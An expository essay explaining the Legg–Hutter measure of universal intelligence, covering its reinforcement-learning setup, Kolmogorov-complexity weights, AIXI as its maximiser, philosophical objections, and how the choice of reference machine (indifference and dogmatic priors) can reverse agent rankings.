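# The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence: which agents it rewards and how its weights are chosen

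## Agents, environments and program length

The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) started from the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically. The measure assigns each agent a single number, which is its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer program can describe, with simpler environments given more weight.

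The measure draws on two older theories. The agent, the environment and the reward come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act by trial and error. The weights come from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex an object is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That theory developed largely around prediction, where the predictor does not change what it predicts. Most of the difficulties with the measure arise because an agent's actions do change its environment.

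### Acting for reward

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter wanted to give the agent a goal without assuming that it understands language, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent's one fixed goal is to collect reward, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

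Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. Each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2). A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter of the time each, so a player who always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round and cannot do better. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, so always guessing 2 is better. The player does not know in advance how the coins are biased and has to find out by playing.

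A *history* is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any possible history; the theory mostly treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. An *environment*, written μ or ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. In a coin-guessing game, for example, "always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history, while a better player would count heads and switch its guess when the coins look biased.

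Under these definitions, what happens in one round may depend on any earlier round. An environment may withhold reward in round 1,000 because of something the agent did in round 3. Most work on reinforcement learning rules this out by assuming that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, drops this assumption. It also allows traps, which are bad situations that the agent can never escape.

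A stream of rewards still has to become a single number. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every cycle. The other spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle from there on. After 100 cycles the first agent has collected about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 cycles the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. To choose between them one has to say how much later rewards matter, and the standard device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward a little more for each step of delay. The *value* of policy π in environment μ is then

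$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i} r_i\right], \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle i and **E** is the average over all the histories that π and μ can produce together. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts as 0.42, and one that lies a hundred steps ahead counts as 0.004. The quick agent then has a value of 0.9 and the explorer a value of about 0.21. With γ = 0.999 the explorer has the higher value, at about 0.94, so the ranking of the two agents depends on γ, which is not part of either agent.

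The *effective horizon* is how far ahead rewards still matter. Legg and Hutter put it at 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95. This is a rule of thumb, since 36% of the weight still lies beyond step 20. Leike defines it more strictly, as the number of steps after which no more than a small share ε of the remaining weight is left. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 5%, that is 59 steps. Under both definitions, a geometric discount keeps the horizon fixed. Some other discount functions lengthen it as the agent ages. For example, if step i has weight 1/i², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Legg and Hutter found any fixed horizon unacceptable in a universal measure, because some task always needs a longer one. Their final definition has no discount and instead admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Leike keeps a general discount function.

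### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Legg and Hutter admit only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Such an environment can be random. A very short program can calculate the probabilities of a fair coin's tosses, even though no program can produce the particular tosses. There are infinitely many computable environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

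Legg and Hutter settle the matter with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

Putting Occam's razor into a formula requires a measure of simplicity. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of calculation, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine T, because some program makes it give the same output as T on every input. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal, and so, in effect, is a programming language. *Kolmogorov complexity* is defined relative to one fixed universal machine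 U, called the *reference machine*. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a program of a few lines can print it with a loop. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no such shortcut, and the shortest program for them has to contain more or less the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments in a list and define K(μ) as the complexity of μ's number. No program can compute K in general, because a search for the shortest program keeps running into candidates that continue without any sign that they will never stop.

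K also depends on U, and the *invariance theorem* limits by how much. Take a second universal machine U′. Since it is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. Put q in front of the shortest program for x on U, and the result is a program for x on U′. So the complexity of x on U′ exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q, and the same argument works in the other direction. There is therefore a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on x, such that

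$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

An environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most c bits, so it multiplies or divides any weight by at most 2^c, which is about 1,000 for c = 10 and about 10³⁰ for c = 100.

The theorem sets no upper limit on c. For any string, however irregular, there is a universal machine with that string built in, on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard this as a nuisance that only contrived machines cause. They would restrict the theory to "natural" machines, those with a short compiler on some standard machine that everyone accepts. They also admit that no such standard exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular.

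### Why a predictor survives a bad machine

Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction in the 1960s. Feed the reference machine random bits, one coin toss for each, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs p that produce x and have no superfluous bits at the end. A particular 20-bit program turns up by chance about a thousand times as often as a particular 30-bit one, so short programs dominate the sum. Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights from a principle of indifference. Give every string of some great length ℓ the same weight. A program of k bits, followed by any padding whatever, accounts for 2 to the power ℓ − k of these strings, which is a share of 2 to the power −k. Short programs come out ahead because there are more ways to pad them.

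One can also write M as the *universal mixture*, ξ, a weighted average of all the candidate probability rules, each with a weight of about 2^−K. One predicts with ξ by conditioning on the symbols seen so far.

Some programs stop printing after finitely many symbols, so the probabilities that M gives to the possible continuations of a string can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. A function that allows this shortfall is called a *semimeasure*. The theory uses semimeasures because a program can list all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, whereas no program can list exactly the computable probability measures.

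A predictor that always names the symbol to which the mixture gives the highest probability makes few mistakes. Suppose a deterministic rule with K = 100 generates the sequence. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. That probability can never fall below 2 to the power −100, because the mixture includes the true rule with that weight, and the rule gives the sequence probability 1. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources in 1978. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, stay below K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies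 the method for long sequences of low complexity.

If the reference machine changes, the complexity of the true rule rises by at most c, and the limit on mistakes rises from 100 to 100 + c. On an absurd machine, c might be a million and the predictor might be useless for a very long time, but it still makes only finitely many mistakes. Leike accordingly says that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine, while no finite-time guarantee holds for all machines at once. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise accepts that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate, but adds that computable approximations to these priors do not always converge with one another, which complicates using the method in practice.

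It is less clear that Occam's razor explains the predictor's reliability. The argument about mistakes used only the fact that the true rule has *some* positive weight w. Any other positive weights would also give a finite limit, namely the base-2 logarithm of 1/w. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the predictor is reliable because of dominance, which means that the mixture's probability for a sequence never drops below a fixed fraction of any candidate's. He doubts that the razor adds anything to that. He also notes that one can replace the fair coin with many other computable random sources and obtain the same class of predictors, but without the simple link to program length. Rathmanner and Hutter, by contrast, see the coin-toss derivation as a fundamental justification of the razor. Sterkenburg is right that a limit exists without the razor, but the choice of weights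 determines how large the limit is for each rule. The universal weights have an advantage here, because rules with short programs get low limits and, as Rathmanner and Hutter report, other reasonable priors give bounds that are about the same or weaker.

All of this depends on the predictor seeing the next symbol whatever it guessed, so that it learns the right answer after every mistake. The Two Coins Game is still prediction in this sense, because the player sees the coins after any guess. Suppose instead that the coins are covered, the player learns only whether the guess earned a reward, and each coin lands heads 70% of the time. A guess of 1 then earns a reward in 42% of rounds, a guess of 2 in 49%, and a guess of 0 in 9%. A player who always guesses 1 will learn the 42% very accurately. But coins that land heads 30% of the time would produce the same 42%, with the figures for 0 and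 2 swapped, so the player can't tell the two cases apart by guessing 1, however many rounds it plays.

Leike proves in general that an agent learning with a Bayesian mixture over a class containing the true environment comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly. There is no such guarantee for the actions it does not take. The influence of a predictor's initial weights fades because it keeps receiving data whatever those weights were, but an agent's weights affect which data it sees. The protection against a bad reference machine may therefore not survive when an agent has to act as well as predict.

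## How the Legg–Hutter score is built and which agents score high

The Legg–Hutter score grew out of a ranking without numerical scores. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter called one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward in the universal mixture ξ is at least as high after every possible history. This *intelligence order relation* leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because each does better than the other after some histories. AIXI ranks highest because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward in ξ. Hutter believed that the relation orders agents by intelligence, but he had no proof, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account of the theory, still presents this as a belief.

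A ranking built around AIXI is weak evidence that AIXI is intelligent. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) says that one first has to examine how people define intelligence and then show how the mathematics relates to it. He and Hutter therefore started from ordinary definitions and formalised them one term at a time.

### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence. W. F. Dearborn called it the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and David Wechsler wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Most of the definitions describe an individual that interacts with its surroundings, has a goal, and does not fully know the situation in advance. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), Legg and Hutter condensed them into the informal definition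 that the formula expresses, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter represent goals as rewards that the environment gives the agent. An agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable effect. Building a goal into each agent would limit the agent to that one goal. With rewards, chess and a version of chess that rewards losing are two environments with the same board and moves, so a sum over environments is also a sum over goals. The drawback is that an agent may fail because it could not do the task or because it never worked out what the task was, and an observer cannot tell which from its rewards alone, a problem shared by psychologists who test animals.

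Legg and Hutter formalized the "wide range of environments" as all computable environments. If they had allowed every probability rule, the class would have been uncountable, and most of its environments would have had no finite description. No computer could test an agent in those environments, and an agent would find little structure in them to learn. Some critics object that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that a computer with enough time could simulate every law of standard physics to any desired precision, including quantum theory and chaotic systems. If physicists found a law that no computer could simulate this way, one could rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation, and computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations. This answer seems good enough, because the definition needs environments to test agents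 in, and the universe does not have to be one of them.

The ability to achieve goals became value, with the cap on total reward in place of a discount. The cap keeps the infinite sum finite, and each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards. The value is then the plain expected total,

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1.$$

Legg points out that the class of environments contains every possible preference between early and late rewards. For example, one environment may give half of its reward in the first cycle and a quarter in the second, while another may give nothing until cycle 1,000. The measure gives simple reward schedules more weight because shorter programs can describe them. An agent also loses whatever reward it misses while learning, so of two agents that end up equally good, the faster learner usually has the higher value.

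Another objection is that rewards in the real universe need not stay under a cap. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, rather than something the universe supplies. The system that does the interpreting can apply the cap. Strictly speaking, the framework should then have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. It could not be part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards would give itself the maximum.

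Legg and Hutter explain why they use Occam's razor to set the weights with a story that Legg calls the dumb luck game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes, and the questioner then moves on to the next one. By round 13 any sensible player is saying yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because they want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for betting on simple explanations, even though some environments punish the bet. "Yes always wins" has a shorter description than "yes wins except in round 13, when it kills", so weights that fall with program length favour the agent that says yes. They chose a factor of one half per bit because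 a bit can take two values. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a ground for the definition.

Putting the terms together gives the score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where E is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Every agent gets a number, so any two agents have an order, which Hutter's relation could not provide. The score achieves this by counting expected reward from the first cycle only. What a policy would do after a history that it never reaches makes no difference to it.

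### A sum over three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A generalist earns 0.6 in each. A specialist earns the full 1.0 in the most complex one and 0.1 in each of the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Weight × value | Specialist's value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
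| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 1.0 | 0.03125 |
| **Score** | | | **0.244** | | **0.069** |

Perfect play in the third environment adds 0.031 to an agent's total score. The generalist would gain as much by improving from 0.6 to 0.725 in the first. To match the generalist's total, the specialist would have to earn about 0.57 in both of the simpler environments, close to the generalist's 0.6 in the first.

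In the full sum, an environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so mastering that one alone can't noticeably raise an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the score for being almost completely determined by environments of up to 100 bits, although nearly all environments are more complex. This claim is less obvious than it seems, because there can be as many as 2ⁿ environments of n bits, and their combined weight may be far greater than that of any one of them.

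### From random play to planning

Legg and Hutter check their definition on a series of agents whose order seems clear in advance. The weakest picks its actions uniformly at random. It still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even simple regularities. They rank it lowest among agents that are not actively trying to fail.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also does badly. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to modify Deep Blue. Legg notes that even a program that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… scores higher than Deep Blue, because those two environments have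 very short programs. He concedes that this is counterintuitive but says it happens only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He also concluded that, by this measure, artificial intelligence had gone backwards as the field built more and more specialised systems.

An agent one step above the random agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action. In 90% of cycles it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and in the other 10% it acts at random. Legg and Hutter say that it earns more than the random agent in almost all environments, because nearly all of them have some structure that it can learn this way. They rank it above Deep Blue for the same reason.

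Their next example is the *alternating game*, in which the agent chooses between "up" and "down" and observes only its reward. In cycle k, the reward is 2 to the power −k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and zero otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, which earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The table learner cannot find this strategy because its table does not record its previous action.

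The table learner does worse than chance in this environment. The random agent switches actions half the time and earns 0.25 on average. The table learner earns about 0.18 if it breaks ties at random and treats untried actions as worth nothing. Once an action has earned a reward, the learner keeps repeating it, and repeating an action never earns a reward here. So the claim that the table learner beats the random agent applies to the weighted sum, and it fails in this environment, which is one of Legg and Hutter's examples.

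An agent that keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate. It has very little time to learn in this version of the game, since 15/16 of the available reward is gone after cycle 5. But the class also contains a version that gives a reward of 1/1,000 for each switch during the first 1,000 cycles. In that version, the agent with the longer memory would get nearly 0.95, missing the rest mainly because of its random actions, and the random agent would get 0.5.

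Legg and Hutter argue that a longer memory generally gives a higher score, because the agent can adapt to every regularity that one with a shorter memory can exploit, and to others. Their argument leaves out the time it takes to fill a larger table. With ten possible observations and two actions, the simple learner has 20 entries to fill, while the agent that also remembers the previous step has 400, not counting rewards. In environments where only the latest observation matters, the agent with the longer memory will learn more slowly and lose reward in the meantime.

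Both agents look only one reward ahead, so they do badly in the *slide game*. An agent at the bottom of a slide can rest, for a reward of 2 to the power −(k+4) in cycle k, or climb, for no reward. From the top it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and receives a reward of 2 to the power −k. Resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while alternately climbing and sliding gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. An agent that maximises only the next reward rests, apart from the occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter's last simple agent chooses its action by the estimated sum of the next two rewards, so it climbs once its estimates are good enough. This agent would still fail on a slide with ten rungs, and each longer horizon lets an agent do well in more environments.

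The order of these agents is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and do not prove the inequalities. They say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They also do not know where humans belong in the order. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human sense organs, which are unlike the signals from most computable environments. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans may not score so high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

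### AIXI as the maximiser

No such guesswork is necessary at the top of the scale. An agent's score equals its expected reward in a lottery that draws one environment at the start, each with a probability equal to its weight, without the agent knowing which one was drawn. In the example with three environments, the lottery draws the first with probability 0.25, the second with 0.125 and the third with 0.03125. In the remaining 59% of cases, the agent gets nothing. The generalist's expected reward is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 0.6, which equals its score of 0.244.

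The lottery is itself an environment, namely the universal mixture ξ. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, write the equality out:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu.$$

It holds because expected reward is linear: the expectation in a weighted average of environments is the weighted average of the expectations.

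An agent with the highest possible score therefore maximises expected reward in ξ, as AIXI does. AIXI starts with the weight 2^−K for each environment. After every cycle it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment assigned to the latest observation and reward, so environments that predicted badly count for less. It then considers all possible futures, weights them by their probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike states that, for any class of environments and any weights, a policy has the maximal score if and only if it has the highest initial value in the corresponding mixture.

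So AIXI ranks first because of how the score is defined, and Legg calls it the most intelligent agent "by construction". Its rank therefore can't count as evidence that the score measures intelligence. The simple agents are a better test because their scores could conflict with people's prior judgments, as Deep Blue's score does.

The agent with the highest average also does not necessarily do best in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to full reward forever and action 1 to none, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot do well in both. If these were the only two environments, the top scorer would choose the action that suits the simpler one and get nothing in the other.

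Hutter's original AIXI has a limited horizon or discounts future rewards, so Legg has to remove the discounting and restrict AIXI to environments with capped rewards before it matches the score. Without discounting, however, a best policy need not exist. Suppose an environment has a button that works only once and gives a reward of 1 − 1/k if the agent presses it in cycle k. The reward stays within the cap, but waiting one more cycle always yields more, and waiting forever yields nothing. This example does not show that the whole mixture lacks a best policy, but it does mean that the existence of one needs a separate argument. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, avoid the difficulty by restoring the discount, and they also widen the class to include semimeasures. With discounted, bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts (a percept is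 an observation together with a reward), every environment has an optimal policy, including the mixture ξ.

In this version, value again lies between 0 and 1, but no agent can score exactly 0 or 1. The class contains an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, and another that always gives 0. If each had a complexity of 10 bits, every score would lie between about 0.001 and 0.999. The capped version has similar environments, such as one that gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and nothing afterwards.

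The lowest score belongs to the agent that minimises expected reward in ξ, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser, so scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose weights that give the random agent a score of exactly 1/2. One way is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, where the rewards are replaced in this way. If the weights add up to 1, every agent that ignores its rewards then scores 1/2. Deep Blue would be one of them, because its score at chess is offset by its score in the mirror-image game, where losing is rewarded.

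### Objections to judging by performance

The score depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behavior alone in 1981, when the standard proposal was the Turing test. A machine passes that test if judges who converse with it by text can't tell it from a human. Block described a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

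Leike and Hutter prove that an agent using a lookup table can also score close to AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure. The agent stores AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and does anything it likes afterwards. Because later rewards are discounted, a large enough k brings its score as close to AIXI's as one wishes. With a discount factor of 0.95, 90 cycles are enough to bring it within 0.01. Even with only two possible percepts per cycle, that table would need about 10²⁷ entries. AIXI is incomputable, so no general procedure can fill in such tables, but each finished table is finite, so a program could contain it.

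A very high score means that an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter accept that it could do so with an absurdly large table instead of a clever algorithm. David Dowe took the opposite view of the Turing test and proposed that a machine should also need a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out tables. The intelligence may lie in whatever produced the table, but the score measures only the table's performance, not its history.

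John Searle's Chinese room is a related case. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions in Chinese symbols by following written rules. The answers are good, but Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding measurably affects performance in some well-defined environment, the score already includes it. Otherwise, it does not matter for their purpose, which is to build powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion, without denying that these exist.

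The dilemma is persuasive to people who share that purpose, but Searle could accept both halves and still maintain that "intelligence" means something other than performance. Legg replies by comparing the word with "energy". Someone who feels full of energy is not using the physicist's concept, and that is no fault in the physics. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the claim that the formula captures what psychologists and everyone else meant by "intelligence".

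Another objection is that a person can be intelligent while achieving nothing. Legg considers someone thinking in a dark room, Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and speech computer, and a child who rushes through an intelligence test to get outside and play. He answers that calling someone intelligent means that some reasonable test would reveal the intelligence, perhaps an oral test for a blind person or a test with a bribe for the child. An ability that no test could reveal would have no consequences. This answer seems right, but the formula has no term for "some reasonable test". It scores a policy, and Hawking follows different policies with and without his computer. The score applies only after someone has decided how to connect the agent to its environment and how to make it care about the reward.

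The hardest objection to dismiss is that the measure ignores limits on resources. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They are superfluous if limits on computation are unavoidable, because every real agent is then subject to them anyway. They are wrong if the limits could be overcome, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting, vastly more powerful machines were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter do consider intelligence per unit of computation a key goal for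 research, but they treat it as a separate quantity. They also note that the score already favors agents that learn from fewer observations, because those agents lose less reward.

The rat example counts against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it does not show that computing time is irrelevant. In the formal framework the environment waits for the agent's next action, unlike a real opponent or a falling rock. An agent that thinks for a billion years before each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once. Letting the environment change at every tick of a clock would not solve this, because the agent would still have unlimited computation between ticks. Someone who holds Wang's view can therefore argue that the score leaves out the constraint that makes intelligence necessary, and that AIXI, which computes without any limit, is a poor model of intelligence.

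## How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The weights in the score come from program lengths on one reference machine, and the programs for the same environments can have different lengths on another machine. The three environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits could have complexities of 4, 5 and 1 on a second machine. The generalist and the specialist would earn the same rewards as before, but their scores would change.

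| Complexity on first machine | Complexity on second machine | New weight | Generalist: weight × value | Specialist: weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.00625 |
| 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.01875 | 0.003125 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.356** | **0.509** |

The generalist leads by 0.244 to 0.069 on the first machine, but the specialist leads on the second because the one environment it has mastered now has the shortest program.

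No complexity changed by more than 4 bits, so the reversal is consistent with the invariance theorem for c = 4. Under the theorem, each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c, and so does each score, so the generalist's 0.244 could not have fallen below 0.015. But an agent is certain to stay ahead of another only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's. For c = 4 that means 256 times, and the generalist's score was only 3.5 times the specialist's. If the random agent scores 1/2, no agent can reach even twice its score, so the theorem can't guarantee that any agent outranks random play, even for c = 1, where the required factor is 4.

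A predictor with bad initial weights recovers because it updates them as data arrive, but the Legg–Hutter score always uses the weights set before the first observation.

### Two bad priors

Leike and Hutter worked out how much damage a badly chosen machine can do. In their setting, a prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. Their first step is a lemma about blending. Take any universal mixture ξ and any environment ρ in the class, and form

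$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho, \qquad q > 0,\quad q' \ge 0,\quad q + q' \le 1,$$

where q and q′ are rational numbers. The blend is again a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least the share q of its old weight and so still has a positive one. Since q can be as small as one likes, a universal prior can put almost all its weight on a single environment of someone's choosing.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, by Müller, gives an example of a machine that implements such a blend. On an ordinary machine, the string of results from a million coin tosses has a probability of about 2 to the power −1,000,000. A second machine prints that string when its program is 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine when the first bit is 1. It can do everything the ordinary machine can, using programs one bit longer, but it gives the string a probability of more than one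 half.

The *indifference prior* concerns an agent with a finite lifetime, for which rewards after step m do not count. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter alter the reference machine so that the first m bits of every program serve as a key. Where bit k of the key is 1, the machine flips the agent's k-th action before the environment receives it. Each environment now has 2^m versions, one per key, with programs of the same length. If the original environment rewarded action 1, half of the versions reward action 0, so both actions have the same expected reward. Experience does not help, because knowing the first ten bits of the key gives no information about the eleventh. All policies therefore have the same score on this machine, so every policy is optimal.

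The machine is unusual in having no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter also note that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the limit on mistakes is higher than m and guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. So the indifference prior doesn't show that a bad machine harms agents more than predictors.

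The *dogmatic prior* does show this, without limiting the agent's lifetime. For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, we can define an environment ν that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities, as long as the agent does what π would do. Once the agent departs from π, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The policy has to be computable so that a program can check the agent's actions against it.

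The last step is to blend ν with ξ. With the weights that Leike uses in a later version of the proof, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\nu + \varepsilon\,\xi.$$

For ε = 0.01, AIXI starts with a weight of 0.99 on ν and 0.01 on the ordinary mixture. Suppose it has followed π so far and is choosing its next action.

- If it keeps following π, it expects the same reward from ν as from ξ, because the two agree about everything that happens under π. Call this value V.
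- If it departs, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ. The total is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

AIXI therefore follows π whenever V is above 0.01. While it does, its experience cannot change the weights of 0.99 and 0.01, because AIXI shifts weight only between environments that predict differently, and ν and ξ make identical predictions along π. AIXI could distinguish them only by departing from π. If the rewards under π become so poor that V falls below 0.01, AIXI is no longer guaranteed to follow π and may risk departing from it.

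Leike and Hutter apply this to a game in which the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half. Each bit has only two possible values, so AIXI can infer the correct one even from a reward of 0. It can therefore learn the pattern and become nearly certain of the next bit. It still gives the wrong answer whenever π does, because it expects hell if it gives the right one.

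The same blend hardly affects a pure predictor. Cutting the true rule's weight to a hundredth of its former value raises the upper bound on the number of mistakes the predictor makes by fewer than seven, since the base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6. Sterkenburg attributed the predictor's reliability to dominance, and ξ′ still dominates ξ, with a factor of 0.01. Dominance is enough for a predictor that sees the right answer whatever it guesses, but not for an agent that must give up reward, or believes it must, to find out what another action would bring.

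Leike concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. He finds that any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable to a dogmatic prior if its class of environments includes some it can't recover from and one may reweight them freely.

### From bad priors to bad scores

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI act like π only while V, π's value under ξ, stays above ε. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are only finitely many histories of up to 90 steps. V is above zero after each of them, so ε can be set below all of these values. On the resulting machine, AIXI copies π for at least 90 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 steps carry 99% of the weight on rewards, so AIXI's value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment, including environments that no program can compute.

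It follows that AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, a corollary that Leike and Hutter head "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The agent that minimises expected reward has the minimum score, and a lookup table with that agent's first 90 actions scores within 0.01 of it. Because the table is a computable policy, there is a dogmatic prior for it. AIXI with that prior copies the table and scores within 0.02 of the minimum on the ordinary machine, although it has the highest possible score on its own machine.

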